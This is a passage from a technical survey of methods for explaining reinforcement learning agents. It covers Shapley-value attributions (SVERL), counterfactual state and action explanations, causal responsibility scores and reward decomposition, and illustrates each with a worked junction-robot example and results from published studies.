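- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value in it is the same weighted sum.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every group have equal values.
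- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any group has a value of 0.

Nullity does not follow from efficiency, linearity and symmetry, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Dividing the total equally among all players satisfies all three but gives a share to players who add nothing.

### Features as players

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, treat the features of a state as the players. Their framework is called SVERL, and they extended it in their 2025 paper. A group C is now a set of features whose values are known, while the rest are hidden. Behaviour, outcomes and predictions each have their own game:

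- Behaviour: v(C) = E[ π(a | S) | S_C = s_C ]. This is the average probability of the action a over all states S that share the known feature values s_C, weighted by how often the policy visits them.
- Outcomes: v(C) is the expected return from state s if the agent acts on those averaged probabilities whenever it is in s and follows its usual policy everywhere else.
- Predictions: v(C) = E[ V̂(S) | S_C = s_C ], where V̂ is an estimate of the state's value. This is the average estimate over the same states as in the behaviour game.

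In the prediction game, hiding a feature changes what an observer expects but never what the agent does, so explaining a value estimate does not explain the return the agent actually obtains. The 2023 paper gives the example of a small grid where the best move is north from every square. Going north is worth 8 from the two squares further from the goal and 9 from the two nearer ones, so an observer who knows neither coordinate predicts 8.5. In one of the further squares, learning the vertical coordinate lowers the prediction to 8, and the coordinate's Shapley value is −0.5. But an agent that could not see the coordinate would still go north and still get 8, so the coordinate's Shapley value in the outcome game is 0.

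A feature's score can even be positive in one game and negative in another. In an example from the 2025 paper, an agent plays a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with two-letter codes made of A and B. It guesses AA, learns that one letter is right and in the right place, and then tries BA. The clue scores highly for behaviour and for outcome, because it narrows the possible codes to two. Its score for the prediction is strongly negative, because a clue of 0 would have left only one possible code. Someone who treated the prediction scores as reasons for the action would wrongly conclude that the clue counted against guessing BA.

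### Two vehicles at a road sign

Beechey and colleagues compare two versions of the self-driving vehicle at the first junction. Vehicle A uses only the arrow, while vehicle B turns right if it sees either the arrow or the distance. The table gives each vehicle's probability of turning right when different parts of the sign are visible, and the resulting Shapley values.

| | Both visible | Arrow only | Distance only | Neither | Value of arrow | Value of distance |
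|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Vehicle B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For vehicle A, the arrow adds 0.5 whether it appears before or after the distance. For vehicle B, whichever of the two appears first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25. The two vehicles drive identically when the whole sign is visible, so their scores differ only because of what they would do with part of it hidden, which an ordinary policy does not specify.

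### Three sets of scores for the junction

Suppose the robot at the junction meets all eight combinations of its three features equally often, and never goes Right when another action is just as good. Right is worth at least 6.1 and beats the other actions when there is a parcel, but is worth 0 or −2 and never beats them when there isn't. The robot therefore goes Right exactly when there is a parcel.

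When no features are known, the average probability of Right is 0.5. Learning that the parcel is present raises it to 1, whatever else is known, and learning about the floor or the charger never changes it. So the parcel's Shapley value is 0.5, and the other two features have a value of 0.

For the other two games, we must also assume that the robot goes Left whenever there is no parcel, even if there is no charger either.

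| Game | Nothing known | Everything known | Parcel | Wet floor | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of Right) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 5.55 | 6.1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction (estimated value) | 4.8 | 6.1 | 1.425 | −0.75 | 0.625 |

The charger scores 0.625 for the prediction because states with a charger are worth more on average, although it affects neither the choice nor the return here. The wet floor reduces Right's lead over Left from 3.1 to 1.1, but it scores 0 for behaviour because the behaviour game counts only features that can change the choice, and the parcel outweighs the wet floor.

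With two identical parcels, each present half the time, the robot would go Right in three quarters of cases. Shapley values split the remaining 0.25 equally, so each parcel gets 0.125, whereas removing one parcel at a time gives each a score of zero. The scores also depend on how common the features are. If a single parcel were present 90% of the time rather than half the time, its score for behaviour would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, with no change in the policy.

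### What it means for a feature to be unknown

An agent normally sees every feature, so computing Shapley values requires defining what it would do without some of them. Beechey and colleagues consider training a new policy on the remaining features, but that policy would solve a different problem and might act differently for unrelated reasons. They also consider replacing the hidden features with a placeholder, but the agent has never learned that the placeholder means "missing". They choose conditional averaging, which averages the policy over only the states that match the known features. They prove that, among policies that use only the known features, this average has the lowest mean squared error relative to the original policy.

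The main alternative is marginal averaging, which keeps the known values and fills in the hidden ones from states drawn at random, ignoring which values occur together. Both kinds of averaging give the same scores at the junction, because the features there are independent, but they give different scores at the road signs.

Suppose vehicle A meets only two signs, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles", equally often, and its policy uses only the arrow. Under conditional averaging, knowing that the distance is 10 miles leaves only the first sign, at which the vehicle always turns right. The distance is therefore as informative as the arrow, and each scores 0.25. These are the same scores as vehicle B's, even though vehicle A's policy never uses the distance. Marginal averaging combines "10 miles" with a left arrow half the time, so the probability of turning right stays at 0.5 and the distance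 correctly scores 0.

But no sign in this world says "left, 10 miles", so the marginal scores for a policy that reads both parts of the sign depend on what it would do if it saw one. If it follows the arrow when the two parts conflict, the arrow scores 0.5 and the distance 0. If it follows the distance, the scores are reversed, and if it tosses a coin, each scores 0.25. The same off-distribution objection applies to saliency maps. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between the two kinds of averaging a catch-22. It cites work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanations made them look fair.

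Researchers disagree about whether to drop a feature by marginal or conditional averaging. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal averaging. They note that the justification for SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley explanations, relies on conditional averages, but the software computes marginal ones as an approximation. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management, because marginal averaging tests a model on cases that never arise and can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) similarly finds marginal averaging acceptable for reconstructing a model's decision boundary,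 since impossible cases such as teenage grandmothers matter less for that purpose.

Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional averaging, partly because trained networks tend to use every feature to some degree, so a feature with exactly no effect is rare. That is a fair point about networks, but conditional scores can't show which inputs the policy uses, so they don't help someone who wants to know whether this vehicle uses the distance. They are useful to an observer who has to predict the agent's action, because they show which information would be enough to do so.

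Conditional scores also depend on which features are included. Suppose the robot had a fourth feature, "parcel label detected", that always matched "parcel present". Each would score 0.25, so the parcel would appear half as important as before. Kumar and colleagues show that such a copy can also change the score of an unrelated feature, because that feature now comes after the duplicated information in two thirds of the orders instead of half. They point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore give different results. One published response is to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects, which requires some knowledge of the causes.

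### Do the axioms suit explanation?

The axioms guarantee unique scores only for a given characteristic function. At the road sign, the scores 0.5 and 0 satisfy all four axioms under one function, and 0.25 and 0.25 satisfy them under another. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) stress that the axioms govern how to combine the values of the groups and cannot correct a badly chosen characteristic function. They regard efficiency as the only axiom essential for explanation, because it ties the scores to the quantity being explained.

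Dropping the other axioms allows other ways of sharing credit. In one example, a model adds two independent inputs and ignores a third, which is correlated with the first. At a correlation of 0.9, the ignored input's Shapley value is about 20% of the variation in the output. Under an alternative method, proportional marginal effects, the ignored input gets no credit and the other two share it equally.

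Linearity is the most disputed axiom. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two", since adding two games together seldom means anything. In SVERL, a weighted sum of two games can represent an agent that picks at random between two policies on each step. But this agent will usually visit states in different proportions from either policy, so its game need not be the weighted sum of the two policies' games.

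*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawback that linearity can have. In any game with at least three players, one can change the values of the groups so that a different order of players does best on the insertion test, while every Shapley value stays the same. The paper also gives two four-player games in which ranking the players by Shapley value produces the best possible insertion score. In the sum of those two games, ranking by Shapley value produces the worst possible score.

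Linearity helps with contrastive questions because it lets one subtract a feature's score for one action from its score for another. At the junction, the parcel contributes 0.5 to the probability of Right and −0.5 to that of Left, so its score for "Right rather than Left" is 1. Without this subtraction, as Kumar and colleagues observe, Shapley values explain why the output differs from its average. Few people ask about that difference, and Kumar and colleagues add that no actual case may have the average output. Here the average probability of Right is 0.5, but the robot never goes Right with that probability.

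They add that a high score doesn't show a person what to change. If a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x is their only feature, then x = 1 gives the highest possible score, 2. If x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average score is 0, so the feature's Shapley value at x = 1 is +2. Any change to x would lower this person's score, but they might well conclude from the positive Shapley value that a higher x would raise it.

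A harsher criticism is that Shapley values can give zero credit to the feature that determines the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two binary inputs. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 1.5 if x₂ = 1 and −0.5 if x₂ = 0. The case to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1, and all four input combinations are equally likely.

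| Known | Neither | x₁ only | x₂ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

Learning x₁ first raises the average by 0.25, and learning it second lowers it by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. The value of x₂ is 0.25, although x₂ makes no difference once x₁ = 1. These values correctly account for why the output is 1 instead of 0.75, but they mislead someone who wants to know what guarantees the output. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes this to counting every group of features, including some that should have no bearing on an explanation.

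The criticism applies only partly to SVERL's behaviour game. If a deterministic policy takes an action whenever a certain feature is present, revealing that feature makes the action's probability 1. The feature can then score 0 only if the policy takes the action in every state. An irrelevant feature can still receive credit. In the prediction game, an irrelevant feature can receive credit and a relevant feature can also score 0.

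Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but define v(C) as 1 if the known features guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. With this definition, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. At the junction, the parcel would score 1. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets and report essentially no correlation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap among the top features was 0 for images of handwritten digits, which fits that conclusion, but 0.84 for the iris flower dataset, which hardly does.

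### The cost of trying every combination

An exact explanation requires an average over the states for every subset of the n features, so the number of terms grows as 2ⁿ times the number of states, which gives 64 at the junction. Beechey and colleagues describe a four-by-four game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as the feasible limit of exact computation. Explaining outcomes is harder still, because each subset of features in each state defines a slightly different policy whose expected return must be computed.

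*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains neural networks to estimate the scores instead. For behaviour, one network takes a state with random features hidden and predicts the agent's action probabilities. States with different action probabilities may look the same once some features are hidden, so the best prediction is the average of their probabilities, which is the characteristic function. A second network learns to output a score for each feature such that the scores of any group add up to the change the first network predicts for that group. A final correction makes the scores satisfy efficiency.

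The mean squared error for outcome explanations fell below 0.01 on a Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states, where the exact answers could be computed. The typical error was therefore below 0.1, which could still matter when the scores are small.

They then trained the networks for behaviour on games with 24, 30 and 36 features. The largest has at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, so an exact explanation of one action would need about 2 × 10²² terms. Training took between 1.8 and 2.1 million updates in each game, with no clear increase for larger games. Nobody can check the accuracy of these scores. The low final error shows only that the second network agrees with the first, which may be wrong. In the one position they show from the largest game, the empty rows for future guesses score close to zero and the most informative recent guesses score highest, which is at least plausible.

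A simpler variant omits the first network. At each update, it picks one state that shares the known features and uses the agent's action probability in that state. The remaining network averages out the noise. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and gave more accurate scores, because the first network's errors no longer affected the second.

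## Counterfactual explanations of states and actions

A counterfactual explanation can identify a change to the state that would have changed the policy's action. For example, the robot at the junction would have gone Left without the parcel. This tells someone what would have made the robot go Left without scoring every feature. A counterfactual explanation can also keep the state the same and describe what would have happened if the robot had gone Left anyway. Running the policy on an altered state shows what it would have done there. Predicting the results of a different action requires a model of the environment and, if chance is involved, an assumption about how the random events would have turned out.

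### The smallest change that alters the action

Finding a counterfactual state is an optimisation problem. Given a state s in which the policy π takes action a, and some other action a′, find the state s′ that minimises

d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′

where d is a measure of distance between states. At the junction, d can simply count the features that change. Of the three single changes, only removing the parcel makes the robot go Left, since Right is still the best action if the floor is dry or the charger is gone. With two identical parcels, the smallest change would be to remove both.

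Some actions have no counterfactual state. Waiting at the junction is never better than both alternatives, whatever the features, because it only postpones a choice the robot could make now. A counterfactual state therefore can't explain why the robot didn't wait, although comparing Q-values easily can. Counterfactual states also don't show how much better one action is than another, since the answer for Left would be the same if the parcel were worth 100.

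### Generated screens for Atari agents

Three true-or-false features allow only seven alternative states, so a program can test whether each one changes the policy's action. A game screen has far more alternatives, most of which the game could not produce. Some change the action through differences too small to see, so they explain nothing to a person.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, therefore trained networks to draw counterfactual screens. Their agent's own network turns the screen into a list of 256 numbers, from which its last layer computes the action probabilities. The method has three steps:

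1. An added network compresses this list into a point z in a smaller space, trained so that points near one another correspond to realistic internal states of the agent.
2. Starting from the point z₀ for the actual screen, the program searches for a point that minimises ‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′)). The first term keeps z close to z₀, and the second raises the probability of the desired action a′.
3. A generator network draws a new screen from the action probabilities at z and a short numerical description of the original screen.

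The generator would ignore the action probabilities if the description already revealed which action the agent took. Olson and colleagues therefore trained the description to prevent another network from predicting the action probabilities from it, so the generator had to get this information from z.

In Q\*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid of cubes, one generated screen shows that the agent would have hopped up and to the left if it had already visited the cube to its upper right. In Seaquest, the agent would have turned its submarine around and fired if an enemy had appeared on the left. Another generated Seaquest screen contains two submarines, which never happens in the game. Thirty people rated the realism of Space Invaders screens from 1 to 6, giving generated screens an average of 4.00 and real ones 4.97. Olson and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically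 significant, but almost a full point is not a negligible gap.

For comparison, the researchers also searched 25 million recorded frames for the one where the agent took a different action and its internal state was closest to the original. These frames were real, but some had many more or fewer enemies than the original or came from just after the game had restarted. The generated screens were better at helping people spot an agent that could not see its own ship. The ship stayed in place in every screen generated for that agent, as it should if the policy ignores the ship.

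### Does the agent take the other action?

The search finds an internal state in which the agent prefers a′, but the agent may not reach that state when it is shown the generated screen. In *SAFE-RL*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) measured validity, which is how often the agent took the requested action. They compared Olson and colleagues' method with their own and with GANterfactual-RL, which treats the task as image translation. GANterfactual-RL alters a screen to resemble those on which the agent takes the requested action, much as image translation can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra.

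SAFE-RL also translates images, but it gives the generator a saliency map m of the original screen and penalises changes outside the salient parts:

‖(s − s′) × (1 − m)‖₁

Here multiplication is pixel by pixel, and the bars denote the sum of absolute values. It also generates all four frames that the agent receives, while the tested version of GANterfactual-RL generates one frame and repeats it. The table gives results for a deep Q-network.

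| | Olson: valid | GANterfactual-RL: valid | SAFE-RL: valid | Olson: pixels changed | GANterfactual-RL: pixels changed | SAFE-RL: pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving | 99.8% | 73.9% | 100% | 99.3% | 79.5% | 57.9% |
| Pong | 91.8% | 66.3% | 94.3% | 95.6% | 56.8% | 55.9% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 29.6% | 46.0% | 53.1% | 23.9% | 19.8% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 100% | 37.0% | 41.6% | 90.2% | 73.6% | 55.7% |

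The perfect scores for Olson and colleagues' method in the last two games are misleading. Samadi and colleagues found that the network had overfitted and kept producing the same scenes, which make the agent take the requested action but are not small changes to the original. Saulières reproduces a comparison in which Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the screen generated by Olson and colleagues' method. SAFE-RL usually changes less, but in these two games the agent did not take the requested action on more than half of its screens. Anyone shown such a screen would draw a false conclusion about the policy. Running the agent on each generated screen and discarding the failures would prevent this with little extra computation.

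SAFE-RL also carries a risk because it relies on a saliency map. If the map misses something the policy uses, it will steer the generator away from changing that feature. When the map is good, the results can be easy to read. In one motorway scene where the agent chose to accelerate, the image generated to make it slow down showed other vehicles all around it. In another scene, GANterfactual-RL moved a vehicle off the road.

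### Near in pixels, far in play

All three methods keep the new screen close to the old one in appearance or in the agent's internal representation. Neither kind of closeness measures how many moves separate the two in the game. Two squares on either side of a wall may be a few pixels apart but twenty moves apart. In Crazy Climber, the climber stays at a fixed height on the screen while the building scrolls, so a single move upward changes much of the picture. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls for measuring similarity in time as well as in features.

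Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, measure distance in actions instead. Their program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the agent would choose a′, and it minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the number of actions in the sequence
- 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would choose those actions, estimated from a softmax of its Q-values
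- 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses a′ at the end, estimated by simulating the sequence several times.

The second quantity excludes routes the agent would not take. In one of Gajcin and Dusparic's examples, an agent can open a door with either a red or a blue key. If it always prefers the blue key, it is misleading to say that it would have gone to the door had it already picked up the red one. The program searches a tree of possible sequences, spending more time on promising branches, and keeps only end states in which the agent chooses a′.

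Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared three versions of RACCER with GANterfactual-RL on a simulated bicycle-sharing scheme. The agent moves bicycles between five stations and observes 38 features. One version of RACCER changes the agent's recent actions to find what would have had to be different, and the other two look forward in time. Of the counterfactual states that GANterfactual-RL generated for 100 states, 82% were plausible, meaning for example that no station held more bicycles than it had room for. All of RACCER's were plausible, as expected, since it finds them by running the simulation. RACCER took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation, while GANterfactual-RL took under a millisecond after about 16 hours of training.

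Whether a counterfactual state has to be reachable depends on its purpose. A person refused a loan needs to know what they can still do, so the state should be one they can reach. At the junction, no action removes the parcel and leaves the robot where it is, so a search through the robot's actions would never find the state without a parcel. That state still best shows what the policy depends on, and it could easily occur on a day when nobody has left a parcel. A counterfactual used for this purpose only needs to be a state that the environment can produce, since the policy's response to any other state may be arbitrary. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes another approach, which trains a model to run backwards and generate an earlier state from which the agent would have taken the action the user expected.

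### What another action would have led to

If every outcome is certain, as in the original junction example, we can find out what would have happened under another action just by running the model forward. Going Left would have given a return of 5 instead of 6.1. When outcomes depend on chance, the observed run also contains information about the robot's luck, and the answer should take that into account.

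A structural causal model represents luck explicitly. Its endogenous variables, such as states, actions and rewards, follow from equations. Its exogenous variables stand for everything outside the equations and have a probability distribution. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, write the transitions of an MDP in this form:

next state = f(state, action, U)

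The variable U represents all the randomness in a transition, so the transition is deterministic once U is fixed. To calculate a counterfactual, one finds the values of U consistent with what happened, changes the action, and recomputes everything that follows using those same values.

Suppose again that the wet floor makes the robot slip one time in ten, which ends the episode with a return of −2. Suppose also that the robot has an extra action, Creep, which follows the same route more carefully. Creeping lowers the risk of slipping to one in twenty, but the first reward is −3 instead of −2. Right is still the best action, with an expected return of 5.29, compared with 5 for Left and about 4.70 for Creep. The robot goes Right and slips. The counterfactual question is whether it would have slipped if it had crept.

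Let U be the floor's grip at that moment, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The robot slips if U is below 0.1 at normal speed, or below 0.05 when creeping. Because it slipped at normal speed, U was below 0.1. In half of those cases U is below 0.05, so the robot would have had a 50% chance of slipping if it had been creeping. The expected return from creeping would have been 0.5 × 5.1 + 0.5 × (−3) = 1.05.

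Resampling the random outcome for the other action gives a 5% chance of slipping, but this predicts a new attempt rather than what would have happened in this one. The mistake is most obvious when the action stays the same. The robot would then have slipped, as it did, yet resampling gives it a 90% chance of staying upright.

Tsirtsis and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2021 to explain whole sequences of decisions. As *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, their method searches for an alternative sequence that differs from the observed one in at most k actions and would have led to a better outcome. With k = 1, it finds the single decision that was most worth changing, given the chance events in that run. It applies to problems with a fixed number of steps and a finite set of actions.

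### The same probabilities, different counterfactuals

The answer of 50% depends on the assumption that poor grip affects both speeds in the same way. Other causal models have the same transition probabilities but give different answers:

| Model | When creeping leads to a slip | Chance of a slip, had this robot crept | Expected return, had it crept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | U below 0.05 | 50% | 1.05 |
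| Separate luck | 5% of the time, independently of U | 5% | 4.70 |
| Opposite luck | U above 0.95 | 0% | 5.10 |

In all three models, the robot slips 10% of the time when it goes Right and 5% of the time when it creeps. No amount of data on what follows each action can distinguish the models, because no run shows both actions under the same luck. Yet the best alternative in this run depends on the model, since going Left would have returned 5, which is better than creeping in the first two models and worse in the third. The identification objection to counterfactual explanations is that neither the data nor the MDP's transition probabilities determine the counterfactual.

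Researchers therefore have to choose a model. Tsirtsis and colleagues use the Gumbel-Max model, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and selects the outcome with the largest total. Changing the action changes the probabilities but keeps the random numbers. With only two outcomes, as here, this gives the same answer as shared luck. Li and colleagues instead reuse the observed luck while the state and action match the observed run, and draw new luck once they differ, which gives the answer for separate luck. As they note, their assumption does not restrict the MDP, because any MDP can be written in this form. For the same reason, the MDP gives no reason to prefer this form to the others.

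Knowing the mechanism can justify a choice. For example, if slips come from patches of poor grip, it is reasonable to assume shared luck. A simulator can repeat a run with the same random numbers, but the result then depends on how its programmer happened to use them for each action. If nothing is known about the mechanism, we can say only that the chance of a slip would have been between 0% and 50%.

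### Separating skill from luck

Li and colleagues combine counterfactuals with Shapley values to measure how much each action contributed to a run's return, treating the actions as the players. To find the value of a group of actions, the program replaces them with choices from a comparison policy, simulates what would have happened, and subtracts the simulated return from the actual return.

One test problem separates skill from luck. The first action leads either to a skill branch, where the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, or to a luck branch, where the reward depends on a coin toss and the last action makes no difference. In a simplified version with only these two decisions, the coin is tossed on entering the luck branch and the comparison policy chooses at random. For a run that wins on the skill branch, letting the comparison policy choose only the first action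 again lowers the expected return from 1 to 0.75. Letting it choose the last action or both again lowers the expected return to 0.5. The Shapley values are therefore 0.125 for the first action and 0.375 for the last.

On the luck branch, the last action correctly gets 0. The first action gets 0.25 if the coin wins and −0.25 if it loses, which averages to zero. So on average the method gives more credit for winning by skill than for choosing the coin, but in any single run the first action gets more credit for a lucky win than for a skilful one.

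The values also depend on when the coin is tossed. If the toss came after the last action, the rule for drawing new luck would require a new toss whenever that action changed. The last action would then get about 0.19 after a win and −0.19 after a loss, even though it doesn't affect the odds. These values also average to zero, but they would be misleading in an explanation of a single run.

Li and colleagues designed the method mainly for training, where averages matter most. They replaced the rewards in proximal policy optimisation with these values. In a 100-step version of the problem with very noisy rewards, their program learned the best policy more reliably than any of the ten or so methods they compared it with. Without the noise, several of the other methods did as well or better.

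The values also explain a run in which an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. When the comparison is with an agent that acts at random, nearly every step gets similar credit, because a single mistake could ruin the plan. When the comparison is with an agent that always heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because that agent would have taken them too. Most of the credit goes to fetching the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the other agent would have got wrong. An action's score thus answers a contrastive question in which the comparison policy supplies the alternative.

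### Graphs of what actions influence

Madumal and colleagues proposed in 2020 to explain an agent's actions with a causal graph of its environment, called an action-influence graph. Each arrow shows how one variable affects another when the agent takes a particular action. For the junction, an arrow labelled "Right" might lead from the robot's position to having the parcel, and another from having the parcel to the return. Following the arrows from the chosen action gives an answer such as "it went Right to get the parcel". Following the arrows for Left leads to the charger, and comparing the two paths answers "why not Left?"

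Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* that the agent learns the equations for the causal graph's arrows during training, as regression models, but that a person has to supply the graph. The method also needs a finite set of actions, and the graph must include variables at which the chains of influence end. Its explanations address the purpose of an action, which many methods leave out. However, their quality depends on the graph, which describes how the environment works and may not reflect how the policy came to choose the action.

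### Causes in the policy's own calculation

Nashed and colleagues, beginning with *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), build causal models of the calculation that produces the policy. One model treats the policy as fixed and the state features as possible causes of the action. Another contains the rewards, transition probabilities and state values, connected by the Bellman equation. Influence in this model runs backwards in time, from later rewards to the present choice, as in value iteration. The equations are known and contain no unobserved randomness, so the identification objection does not apply to them.

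The definition of a cause comes from work by Halpern and Pearl. A set of variables X, with values x, is a weak cause of an event such as "the robot goes Right" if these conditions hold:

- X has the values x, and the event happens.
- For some set W of other variables (the witness set) and some values w, giving X different values and W the values w prevents the event.
- The event still happens if X keeps the values x and any or all of the variables in W take the values w.

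An actual cause is a weak cause that contains no smaller weak cause. Its responsibility is 1/(1 + |W|), where |W| is the number of variables in the witness set, so a cause has less responsibility if other variables must change before it makes a difference.

At the junction, the parcel is a cause with an empty witness set and a responsibility of 1. The wet floor and the charger are not causes, because the robot goes Right whenever there is a parcel. If there were two identical parcels, removing one would change the robot's action only if the other were already gone, so each would be a cause with a responsibility of 1/2.

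Their main algorithm, MeanRESP, goes through possible sets X and tries larger and larger witness sets for each. It counts how many alternative values of X would change the action, takes an average, and divides by 1 + |W|. It can do this for rewards as well as for features, provided that someone specifies which values each reward could have had. If every reward at the junction could be any whole number from −10 to 10, the algorithm gives these scores:

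| Reward | Actual value | Values that would change the action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | 10 | 8 or less | 0.90 |
| Waiting | 0 | 1 or more | 0.48 |
| Second step to the right | 0 | −2 or less | 0.43 |
| Wet floor | −2 | −4 or less | 0.33 |
| Charger | 5 | 7 or more | 0.19 |

The parcel ranks first, as it should. But every reward counts as a cause, and the reward of 0 for waiting scores more than twice as high as the charger's reward, because half of the other permitted values would make waiting forever worthwhile. The order also depends on the permitted range. If rewards could be as low as −100, the wet floor would score far higher than waiting. The scores therefore depend on assumptions about what the rewards might have been, as well as on how the policy was calculated.

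The method can still reveal a badly designed reward. In one of Nashed and colleagues' examples, a robot that will eventually break down can head for one of several goals or stop for repairs. When a repair has a reward of −1, the rewards at two of the goals are causes of the robot's decision to go left. When a repair has a reward of 2, one of those goal rewards is no longer a cause. The robot now goes left to be repaired over and over, and never visits that goal. In the same problem, the method can also identify the transition probabilities that caused the move. A separate search for influential future states picks out the goal that contributes most to the expected return, although the robot is more likely to end up at a different one.

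Checking every combination quickly takes too much computation as the number of features grows, so Nashed and colleagues also provide a version that samples combinations at random. This version returns only true causes, but it can miss some. After ten samples, the chance of missing a cause with a score of 0.5 is at most 0.1%.

The researchers scored state features in four environments using a Shapley method and two of Halpern and Pearl's definitions of cause. The choice of definition affected the results about as much as the choice between causes and Shapley values. In a taxi problem, the scores from the two definitions had a correlation of 0.39, while those from the older definition and the Shapley method had a correlation of 0.71. In the Lunar Lander game, these correlations were 0.74 and 0.88. The researchers see no reason in principle to prefer one version of their scores to another.

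If the policy is a neural network, the method can find causes only among the state features, because the network does not expose rewards and transition probabilities in an interpretable form. Nashed and colleagues also stress that their explanations can cover why an agent chose an action, but not why a chance event turned out as it did. If a robot goes Right and slips, the method can identify the parcel as the cause of going Right but cannot explain the slip.

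## Splitting an action's value by type and time of reward

Reward decomposition splits an action's Q-value into the amount that comes from each type of reward. At the junction, the types could be the parcel, the wet floor and the charger. This method takes the rewards as they are, whereas Nashed and colleagues have to assume what other amounts a reward could have had before they can score it as a cause of an action. One can also split a Q-value by time, into the reward expected on the next step, on the step after that, and so on. Saulières counts 10 works that explain actions by expected rewards, particularly through reward decomposition, and 16 that use expected states.

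### Why the parts add up

Suppose the reward on each step is a sum of rewards of different types, R = ΣR_c, where c stands for the type. The return adds up these rewards over time, with discounting. Adding them up one type at a time gives the same total. The average of a sum is also the sum of the averages, even when the things being added depend on one another. It follows that

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), with the sum over all types c

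where Q_c(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of type-c rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. This is true of any policy, good or bad, but every part has to refer to the same one.

The optimal policy at the junction gives these parts:

| Action | Parcel | Wet floor | Charger | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8.1 | −2 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Left | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
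| Wait | 7.29 | −1.8 | 0 | 5.49 |

After waiting, the robot goes Right, so the parts for Wait are 0.9 times those for Right. The charger adds nothing to Wait because the robot's policy is not to go there on the next step, although it could.

### Comparing two actions

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) uses these parts to answer contrastive questions. Its reward difference explanation (RDX) subtracts each part of one action's value from the same part of another's. For Right rather than Left, the differences are +8.1 for the parcel, −2 for the wet floor and −5 for the charger, which add up to +1.1. The Q-values alone give only this total. For Right rather than Wait, the differences are +0.81 for the parcel and −0.2 for the floor, because going Right now brings both one step sooner.

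An RDX has one number for each type, which can be too many to take in. The reward for a program that plays the video game Dota 2, for example, has more than ten types. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which has a set of advantages, MSX⁺, and a set of disadvantages, MSX⁻. To find them:

1. Add up the sizes of all the disadvantages of the preferred action. Call the total d.
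2. MSX⁺ is the smallest set of advantages that add up to more than d. A program can find it by adding advantages from the largest down.
3. Add up MSX⁺ without its smallest member. Call the result v.
4. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose sizes add up to more than v.

If several sets are equally small, the method uses the one with the larger total. Together, the advantages in MSX⁺ outweigh all the disadvantages that the agent predicts, and MSX⁻ shows why none of those advantages could be left out.

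For Right against Left, d is 7. The parcel's advantage alone exceeds 7, so the parcel is the only member of MSX⁺. Removing it leaves v = 0. Either disadvantage exceeds 0, so MSX⁻ contains the larger one, the charger. The explanation is that the parcel outweighs all the disadvantages of going Right, the largest of which is the charger.

MSX⁻ is more informative when there are more types. Suppose an action has advantages of 6, 4 and 3 and disadvantages of 5, 3 and 1. The disadvantages total d = 9, so MSX⁺ contains the advantages of 6 and 4. Without the 4, v is 6. No single disadvantage exceeds 6, so MSX⁻ contains the two largest, 5 and 3. It shows that the advantage of 6 would not have been enough alone, because these two disadvantages outweigh it.

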